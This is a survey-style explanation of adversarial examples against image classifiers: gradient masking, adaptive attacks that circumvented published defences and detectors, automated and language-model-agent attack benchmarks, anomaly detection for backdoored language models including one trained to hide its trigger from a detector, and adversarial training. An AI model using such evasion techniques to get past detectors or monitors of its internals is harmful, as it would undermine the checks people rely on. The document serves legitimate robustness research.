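An attacker can also get past a loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only such images, and adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels. This works in theory but not in practice against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest one that a generative network can generate. Some of the digits the network can generate are adversarial, but Defense-GAN often fails to find the closest digit and accidentally alters the attacker's image. This flaw in the search also accounts for the accuracy that Defense-GAN kept against a second attack, which used BPDA and succeeded only 45 per cent of the time.

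### Signs that an attack has failed

A tester can look for signs of masking by comparing attacks, because some are strictly more powerful than others. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never succeed more often. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and a larger budget should never lead to fewer successes. Random noise should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, since it can turn the image into a picture of something else. A result that breaks any of these rules shows that the attack is faulty.

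The paper that introduced thermometer encoding contained such a sign. It combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under white-box attack with a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 out of 255. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy further, to 67 per cent. BPDA lowered it to 30 per cent, well below the level that adversarial training reaches without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

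Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks completely circumvented six of those, leaving at most 9 per cent accuracy, and partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN. The other two defences used adversarial training, and they could not refute the claims made for either. One of these had claimed only about 16 per cent accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

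Drawing on this experience, Carlini and colleagues later advised testers to double the number of steps to check that the attack has converged, start it from at least ten random points, and include an attack that uses no gradients. For a randomised defence, testers should first fix the random choices. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the attack probably has a bug. They also advised developers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

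The advice comes with a warning against following it mechanically. Each item is included because it would have exposed the flaw in some real evaluation, but a useless defence might pass them all, and some of the strongest defences fail a few. For instance, attacks that don't use gradients are a good check for gradient masking but do badly against randomised networks. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-examines old defences for every ten that propose new ones.

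### Thirteen defences that had come with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the defences had also improved, they chose thirteen from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Almost all of these papers had reported adaptive attacks, although the case notes describe three that had not. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences using only known techniques. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

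One of the thirteen defences uses error-correcting codes, which come from telecommunications. It gives each class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The answer is the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted row. If the codewords for cat and dog differ in seven places, an attacker has to flip at least four of those digits to change the answer from cat to dog. Because each network has learned a different task, a change to the input that fools one should not fool the rest.

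The developers reported 57 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They also plotted accuracy against budget, noted that it fell quickly, and presented the curve as "crucial evidence" that they were not relying on gradient masking. But the curve was evidence that they were, because the defence still had nearly 40 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image flat grey. Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent. The attack was failing, so the 57 per cent was little evidence of robustness.

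Tramèr and colleagues found the likely reason in the code. Each network produces a score $z$, which the defence maps to the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. To combine the networks, the defence then takes a logarithm and converts the results to probabilities, and the attack takes another logarithm to compute its loss. These steps would cause no problem in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. For a score of 20, $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.999999998, which the usual 32-bit format stores as exactly 1. The slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is then computed as 0, and the attacker's gradient disappears.

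The new attack removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and used a simpler loss, the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong one. Accuracy dropped below 20 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and accuracy dropped below 5 per cent. The developers had credited the codewords with protection that came from rounding errors. Tramèr and colleagues don't rule out that codewords might help in some other design, but the original test was not evidence that the codewords helped.

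The remaining defences failed in other ways. One deliberately masked gradients by keeping only the largest activations in each layer, which made its scores jump at the slightest change. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image smoothed out the jumps, and the accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50 per cent to 0.16 per cent. Another defence averaged the network's scores over mixtures of the input with other images. Its developers claimed about 57 per cent accuracy under adaptive attack. A better attack reduced this to 43.9 per cent, only slightly above the 42.5 per cent of the underlying network alone.

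The hardest case was a set of adversarially trained detectors, one for each class, which Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to survive. Its developers had built a sensible adaptive attack, but that attack raised the scores of all the wrong detectors, when an attacker only has to fool one. Aiming at a single class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent in one version and from 55 to 37 per cent in the other. The mistake here was in the test, although detectors have further weaknesses.

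### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They offered an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that, for any given attack, one can build a defence that stops it but is not robust. A fixed set of attacks can catch simple mistakes, but passing it is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

The best-known fixed set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. It runs four attacks on every image and counts the defence as failing on that image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the third looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and the fourth uses no gradients. AutoAttack requires no tuning, so every defence faces the same test. Its own evaluation included four of the thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded against two of them, while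 the hand-made attacks succeeded completely against both. It also cannot be run directly on most detectors.

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) also tried to automate some of the expert's work. They split existing adaptive attacks into parts: the basic algorithm and its settings, the loss, and changes to the network such as deleting a layer or applying BPDA. Their program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter of the combinations, and repeats the test on more images until one combination is left. It adds a second and a third attack by running the same search on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

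On ten of 24 defences, the program reduced robust accuracy by between 3 and 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The difference depended strongly on the kind of defence. On the network with jumpy activations, now with adversarial training and half the usual budget, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 64.9 per cent. The program reduced it to 63.6 per cent with the default time limit, and to 17.7 per cent when Yao and colleagues allowed far more time per image. On five leading networks that relied on adversarial training alone, the two tools' results differed by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Those networks have no extra parts to remove or work around, so a standard attack is close to the best that the program can build.

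Yao and colleagues accept that their program can only recombine what people have put into it. Against one detector, it reduced accuracy to 3 per cent, while the hand-made attack had reduced it to zero. Still, their disagreement with Tramèr's group is smaller than it looks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that in image classification, unlike in the rest of computer security, simple algorithms such as PGD break defences far better than any human could. The algorithm finds the pixel changes once an expert has given it a loss and a gradient that it can use, and some of the expert's choices come up often enough for a program to try them all.

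Language models can now attempt the whole process of attacking a defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a language-model agent receives a paper about a defence and its code, and has to produce images that defeat the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most would not run after several hours' work, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The code from 46 papers did run, which gave 51 working defences. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be as short and clear as possible.

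In the July conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the teaching versions and 37 per cent of the real ones. The newer Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the teaching versions (79 per cent against 75), but much better on the real ones (30 per cent against 13). Since the teaching versions are real defences in tidier form, much of the difficulty seems to lie in working out what messy code does.

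These are the latest published figures, but the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents may well do better. In related work on attacking language models, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The benchmark scores also have weaknesses. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so a model could have seen them in training, although giving agents the relevant attack paper did not help them much. The benchmark's developers also simplified some defences to get them running, and they warn that a success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

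### What an attacker has to understand

To make their attacks by hand, Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, formed hypotheses about why the original attack had failed, and tested them. For the defence that used codewords, they could identify which operations were hiding the gradient and predict that removing them would leave the network open to attack. By most standards, this is a good explanation of why the defence appeared to work. But it would be just as true if the networks had learned to recognise entirely different things in the pictures, so it doesn't explain why they classify a slightly altered picture of a cat as a dog.

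Attackers can ignore the developers' theory of a defence. One of the thirteen papers contained many proofs that had little to do with how the defence classified an image. The classifier chose the nearest of ten fixed points, so Tramèr and colleagues pushed each image towards the wrong points and reduced accuracy to less than 0.5 per cent. Another defence combined three networks and four scores. They found it more useful to study what its code did than why it was supposed to work, and only one of the four scores made much difference to the answer.

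The attack that finally defeated that defence on CIFAR-10 used the network's internal activations without interpreting them. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered the attacked image until its activations $\Phi$ at an inner layer matched, by minimising

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

Everything the defence computed from those activations then matched what it would compute for the other class, and the attack succeeded every time. The attacker copies the whole list of numbers without needing to know what any of them represents.

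The work only occasionally revealed something about what a network had learned. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. Tramèr and colleagues cut the accuracy of its standard version to 15 per cent but could not lower it much further. While looking for bugs in their attack, they tried the classifier without the deletion and reconstruction, and found that it was slightly robust by itself. They could not push its accuracy below 10 per cent, although its developers had never trained it on attacked images. Its gradients were also unusually easy to interpret, as they often are in adversarially trained networks. Training on damaged images had apparently changed which features the classifier used, but the paper does not explain why.

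## Detecting adversarial examples

A system that cannot classify adversarial examples correctly might still be able to detect and reject them. A detector scores how suspicious each input is, and the system rejects the input if its score passes a threshold. Researchers turned to detection in 2016 and 2017, after most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and many thought detection was the easier problem.

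### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Some detectors measure the input itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training images to those that vary least. Adversarial digits contained much more of the last patterns than ordinary digits did. Other detectors are classifiers. Gong's group trained one on ordinary images and adversarial copies of them, and Metzen's group trained one on the internal activations of the network it was meant to protect.

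Feinman's group used activations without a second classifier. They compared an image's activations $h(x)$ in the last hidden layer with those of the training images $X_t$ from the class $t$ that the network had chosen:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image stops counting as it gets further away. If the network answers "truck" but the activations are far from those of every truck in the training set, $K(x)$ is close to zero and the detector rejects the image.

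One way to set the threshold is to score a batch of ordinary images and pick the value that rejects a tolerable share of them, say 1 per cent. That share is the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector rejects at the same threshold, and a stricter threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the chance that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

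None of these figures tells an operator how often an alarm is real, because that also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a website receives a million images a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It catches 95 attacks and also rejects 9,999 ordinary images, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, checking them takes about 84 hours of work a day. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could reject only about one ordinary image in 10,500. On a test set where half the images are attacks, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

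### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, considered ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that there is a detector. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows its design but has to train a copy on different data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. The detector from Metzen's group caught 99 per cent of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent, with a false positive rate of 28 per cent. At those rates, the website above would have about 280,000 false alarms a day and catch 81 attacks.

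For the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single network with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G_i(x) = Z_i(x) \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G_{N+1}(x) = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\,\max_j Z_j(x).$$

Here $Z_i$ are the classifier's scores for its $N$ classes, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it judges the image adversarial. If the highest class score is 10, a detector score of 0.2 gives the extra class 12, so the merged network outputs "adversarial", while a score of −0.2 gives it 8, and the classifier's own answer stands. An attacker can therefore use an ordinary gradient attack to make the merged network output "dog", which fools the classifier and evades the detector at once. Gong's detector had caught 98 per cent of the unaware attacker's MNIST images, but the informed attack succeeded every time, and the average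 L2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Carlini and Wagner found that the PCA detector was picking up changes to the blank borders of MNIST images. The makers of MNIST centred each digit in a larger frame, so the edge pixels are almost always zero. The last PCA patterns consist mostly of these pixels, and a typical attack changes them slightly, but an attacker can leave the border untouched. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank borders, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between ordinary and adversarial images. Feinman's density score also failed there. In 80 per cent of cases, the adversarial image looked more typical of its new class than the original did of its own.

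Another method from Feinman's group did best. It runs the image through the network many times with random neurons switched off, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95 per cent of the images from an attacker unaware of the detector. It still caught 60 per cent in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which used the merged network. They traced the attack's failure to a badly scaled loss, replaced that loss with an average over several fixed versions of the random network, and then succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The changes to the images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them.

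Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. Later work has given little reason to revise this. In 2020, Tramèr's group bypassed the detectors among the thirteen defences it studied, and most new detectors up to 2021 were still not tested against an adaptive attack. Athalye's group later defeated randomised defences by averaging gradients, which weakens Carlini and Wagner's hope that randomness was the most promising direction.

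### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a reason to doubt new detectors that does not depend on the record of broken ones. He proved that any detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, though the classifier may be too slow to run.

The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one function that returns either a label or a rejection. This function is robust on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if it returns $y$ for $x$ itself and returns either $y$ or a rejection for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

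The new classifier runs the detector on an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have perturbed by up to $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image, or guesses if it finds none.

Wherever the detector is robust, the search must succeed, because the original image $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

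$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

Within that distance the detector never accepts an image with the wrong label, so the label of $x'$ is correct. For example, if a pixel's original brightness is 100 and the detector is robust to changes of 8, the attacker may change the pixel by up to 4, say to 104. The search then covers 100 to 108, which includes the original value and stays within 8 of it.

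Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any image within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. This includes ordinary images near a class boundary, so the detector's accuracy on unaltered images may fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

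Readers can use the theorem to check claims about detection. Suppose a new paper reports that, on CIFAR-10, its classifier gets 5 per cent of ordinary images wrong, its detector rejects 2 per cent of ordinary images, and 3 per cent of attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeed. The errors add up to at most 10 per cent, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 90 per cent. By the theorem, there is then a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier that Tramèr could cite in 2021, trained without extra data, reached about 79 per cent. The claim about detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have beaten that record by eleven points.

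Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best then known. For one detector, the published rates implied at least 56 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 changes of up to 4, while the best classifier had 10 per cent accuracy at half that distance. The paper describing this detector also claimed that it worked on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

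A claim that fails the test may still be true. It could be a real breakthrough, or a fast detector could exist where every equally robust classifier is slow. Tramèr's construction turns a detector into a classifier by searching for an image that the detector accepts, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a deep network. He doubts that the extra computation would help much, because robustness seems to be limited by data. As evidence, though not proof, he notes that adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones, and that his construction uses no more data than the detector did.

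The theorem also allows a modest gain, since a detector can cover twice the distance that a classifier can at the same accuracy. Defences with mathematical guarantees come close to this ratio. One certified classifier had 39 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37 per cent at 8/255. The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch, its number of adjoining pixels, does not obey the triangle inequality. It also does not apply to a detector that only has to catch attackers who are unaware of it.

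### Flagging unusual processing

The detectors described so far look for something odd about the image or the activations it produces. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from the output and checks whether the model produced it in the usual way. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

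Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Christiano wanted to identify the normal reason on trusted cases, then check whether that reason still explains the prediction on each new input. An input can therefore look ordinary and still be an anomaly. An adversarial image might also count as an anomaly if the network labels it "dog" through a different computation from the one it uses for real dogs.

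This plan does depend on a formal explanation of how the weights produce the normal behaviour. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and thought that finding such explanations might be impossible. Christiano suggested testing cruder methods by using them to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor, ideally with the defender committing to a method before the attacker plants the backdoor. Most experiments since then have used statistics of the model's internals instead of an explanation.

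EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model, to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice", and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". The detectors learned from easy Alice prompts only and then had to pick out Bob prompts among harder questions with unfamiliar names. The simplest detector used the Mahalanobis distance,

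$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)},$$

where $a$ is the list of activations for the new prompt, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted prompts. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary.

More elaborate detectors used attribution, an estimate of how much replacing part of the model's activations would change its answer. This is closer to what Christiano had in mind, but it brought no clear improvement. The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.87, the best attribution methods had 0.85, and combining the two kinds of measurement did not help significantly. However, attribution did better on one set of questions, about whether one sentence follows from another.

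EleutherAI also tested the detectors on adversarial images. With an ordinary image classifier, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. With a classifier trained to be robust, it did no better than chance, and an attribution method did only marginally better. An AUROC of 0.8 would be of little use to the website with 100 attacks a day. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could evade the detectors.

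Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, extended the experiment to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. The best method on Mistral could also use the unlabelled test prompts. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Most detectors did well on arithmetic, but the averages for Llama on the other subjects were close to chance, partly because Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on some of those subjects. The detectors also did badly on questions about city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned to treat them differently.

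Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not help either. Detectors that used SAE features had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74 on Llama, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 for those that used the plain activations. Across tasks and layers, one SAE detector's results correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's, so the two were evidently detecting the same differences. Johnston and colleagues had trained the SAEs on the original model, not the fine-tuned versions, which may have put them at a disadvantage. They think such methods might be adequate for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

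### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, presented at the ICML conference, avoid activations altogether. They make small random changes to the network's weights, about 2,000 times in the image experiments, and record how the loss on each input goes up and down. Two pictures of aeroplanes that the network recognises by their wings should react to the same changes. If a planted trigger makes the network answer "aeroplane", the loss should follow a different course. The score is the correlation with the trusted inputs, for example

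$$\max_{c}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{z \in T_c}\ \operatorname{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

where $T_c$ is the set of trusted images in class $c$, $w$ are the altered weights, and $\hat{y}$ is the network's original answer for $x$. A low score means that no class of trusted images behaves like the new one.

They argue from theory that a backdoor must preserve accuracy on ordinary images, so it must depend mostly on combinations of weights that those images hardly use. In a small network of about 12,500 weights, they confirmed that ordinary and triggered images are sensitive to different combinations. The argument fits backdoors better than adversarial examples, because an attacker who only alters an image has to work with the combinations the network already uses.

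BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors, rates defences by

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1\big),$$

where the two differences are the falls in the attack's success rate and in ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Cutting the attack's success from 100 to 10 per cent at a cost of 4 points of accuracy scores 0.93, which is also the average that Keenan and colleagues report for their best method on single inputs. The next best defence averaged 0.83. These figures are for classifiers whose developers had put the trigger in 5 per cent of the training images. At 0.1 per cent, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

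Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest test score for each detector, including their own. The comparison is fair, but an operator who has to choose a threshold in advance would probably do worse. The formula also gives attacks and ordinary inputs equal weight. Wrongly rejecting 4 per cent of ordinary images lowers the score by only 0.02, but would cause about 40,000 false alarms a day on the website.

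A version of the method that compares a whole batch at once had an AUROC on adversarial images of 0.98 for PGD, 0.97 for AutoAttack and 0.88 for FGSM. Tramèr's test cannot assess these results, because an AUROC alone does not give a useful bound on robust accuracy. The method is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image, against 0.003 for the next best defence, and 26 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. However, using only an eighth of the weight changes gives nearly the same accuracy on images.

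Keenan and colleagues also tested their detector on a language model that they had trained to hide a backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.66, while theirs was 1.00. But the model had learned to evade a different detector, so the result is weak evidence of how theirs would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner's approach might well work against their detector too. An attacker with the weights could make similar random changes and add a term to the loss that rewards correlation with ordinary images of the target class. Each step would take far more computation than a step of PGD. Keenan and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so their results for adversarial images apply only to attackers who do not take the detector into account.

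## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. Goodfellow's group tried this with FGSM in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues published a version that uses PGD in 2017. Athalye's group examined nine defences in 2018 and could not refute the claims of two, both of which used adversarial training. Most of the image classifiers that have held up under attack since 2017 use methods derived from the PGD version.

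### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss low:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the designer's.

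The training loop alternates between attacking images and updating the weights. The program takes a batch of training images, moves each to a random point within the perturbation budget, and runs projected gradient descent (PGD) with the weights frozen. It then holds the attacked images fixed, computes the loss for their original labels, and adjusts the weights one step to lower that loss. Because the attacked images were computed against the old weights, the program discards them and attacks the next batch from scratch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, both on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

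It isn't obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, since the worst perturbation moves whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, covers the point. If $\delta^*$ is the single worst perturbation, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The ground is level at the top of a hill, so a slight shift in the top's position hardly changes its height, and the program can ignore the shift. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that its conclusion should still roughly hold, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily in their experiments.

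PGD only approximates the inner maximum. It finds some harmful perturbation, not necessarily the worst, and therefore

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

If the right side were close to zero for an image, no allowed change could alter the answer. Training lowers only the left side, which a network can achieve by becoming robust or by resisting only the attack used in training. The second happened when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their wider CIFAR-10 network after three kinds of training.

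| Training images | Unaltered | Under FGSM | Under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Attacked with PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained with FGSM did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones because it had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces. It misclassified every image perturbed with PGD. A network trained with PGD might fail in the same way against some stronger attack. Experiments suggest that it doesn't, but no mathematical proof rules it out.

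Adversarial training can also require a larger network than ordinary training. A very small MNIST network trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image, although it could learn to classify digits well with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the boundary between classes, which has to be more complicated because it must go around a whole box of allowed changes to each image instead of a single point.

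### Results from 2017 to 2026

The first results were very good on MNIST and mediocre on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.3, the MNIST network classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. The same architecture with ordinary training fell to 6.4 per cent under a single step of FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network did better when attackers lacked its weights. Its accuracy was 64.2 per cent on PGD images made with a separately trained copy and 86.0 per cent on those made with an ordinarily trained network, close to its accuracy on unaltered images.

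RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has tracked progress since 2020. It runs AutoAttack on every entry and also lists a lower figure if somebody finds a better attack. According to Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a mirror of the project's documentation, the organisers accept only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the designs that most often mask gradients and favour adversarial training, which partly explains why it dominates the list.

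On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best entry had 65.9 per cent robust accuracy in late 2020 and 70.7 per cent in early 2023. The leader in spring 2026 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68 per cent accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 73.71 per cent under attack. None of the 98 entries in this category that Bunzel (2026) reviewed in *VanillaBench* was more recent than 2024.

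MeanSparse, the second-placed entry, takes the leading network and adds an operator that flattens small variations in its activations. It scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. As has happened with other defences, an adaptive attack then lowered the score. The attack used BPDA to get a gradient through the operator and reduced the score to 73.10 per cent, slightly less than the network had without the operator. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78 per cent under AutoAttack and 42.25 per cent under the adaptive attack, against 42.66 per cent for the underlying network. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and so still puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10.

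On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The top two models listed by Ecosyste.ms are versions of Swin-L, a large vision transformer. One has 78.62 per cent clean accuracy and 59.68 per cent robust accuracy, and the other has 78.92 and 59.56 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52 per cent clean accuracy and 0 per cent robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy is 90.46 per cent, about 17 points above the network's. In 727 of the misclassified images, the attack had apparently removed any clear sign of the labelled object. In 39 per cent of those, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the picture now showed something else. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy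 rises to 79.49 per cent and people's to 96.46 per cent, so the gap is still about 17 points.

This is a rough estimate, because the three people were all members of the research team. It is also biased in people's favour, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes within the budget that would most confuse a person.

### Compute, data and lost accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that attacking every batch with the usual ten PGD steps makes a training step take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The multiple is below eleven because the ten attack steps compute gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

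Adversarial training also needs far more data. As Tramèr pointed out, a large network can learn to resist attacks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new ones. Past a certain point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones, which researchers call robust overfitting. A designer can limit this overfitting by measuring robust accuracy on separate images during training and keeping the best version of the network, or by training on more images. A RobustBench list from late 2020 includes two entries from the same paper with the same architecture, one trained with extra data and one without. The extra data raised robust accuracy from 57.1 to 65.9 per cent and clean accuracy from 85.3 to 91.1 per cent.

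Suitable real photographs soon run out, so later groups generated synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million of them, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. A network they trained on synthetic images alone still reached 71.7 per cent. The quality of the images also matters, because overfitting sets in sooner when they are poor.

Clean accuracy also falls, partly because the network has to give up features that predict labels well but that a small change can reverse. Papers on defences seldom show the size of this loss because they rarely report the same architecture's accuracy after ordinary training. Bunzel found ordinary-training figures to compare with 184 of the 186 networks on four RobustBench lists, though about half came from a similar architecture because none existed for the exact one. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10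 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss drops to 14.0 points, while the other two barely change.

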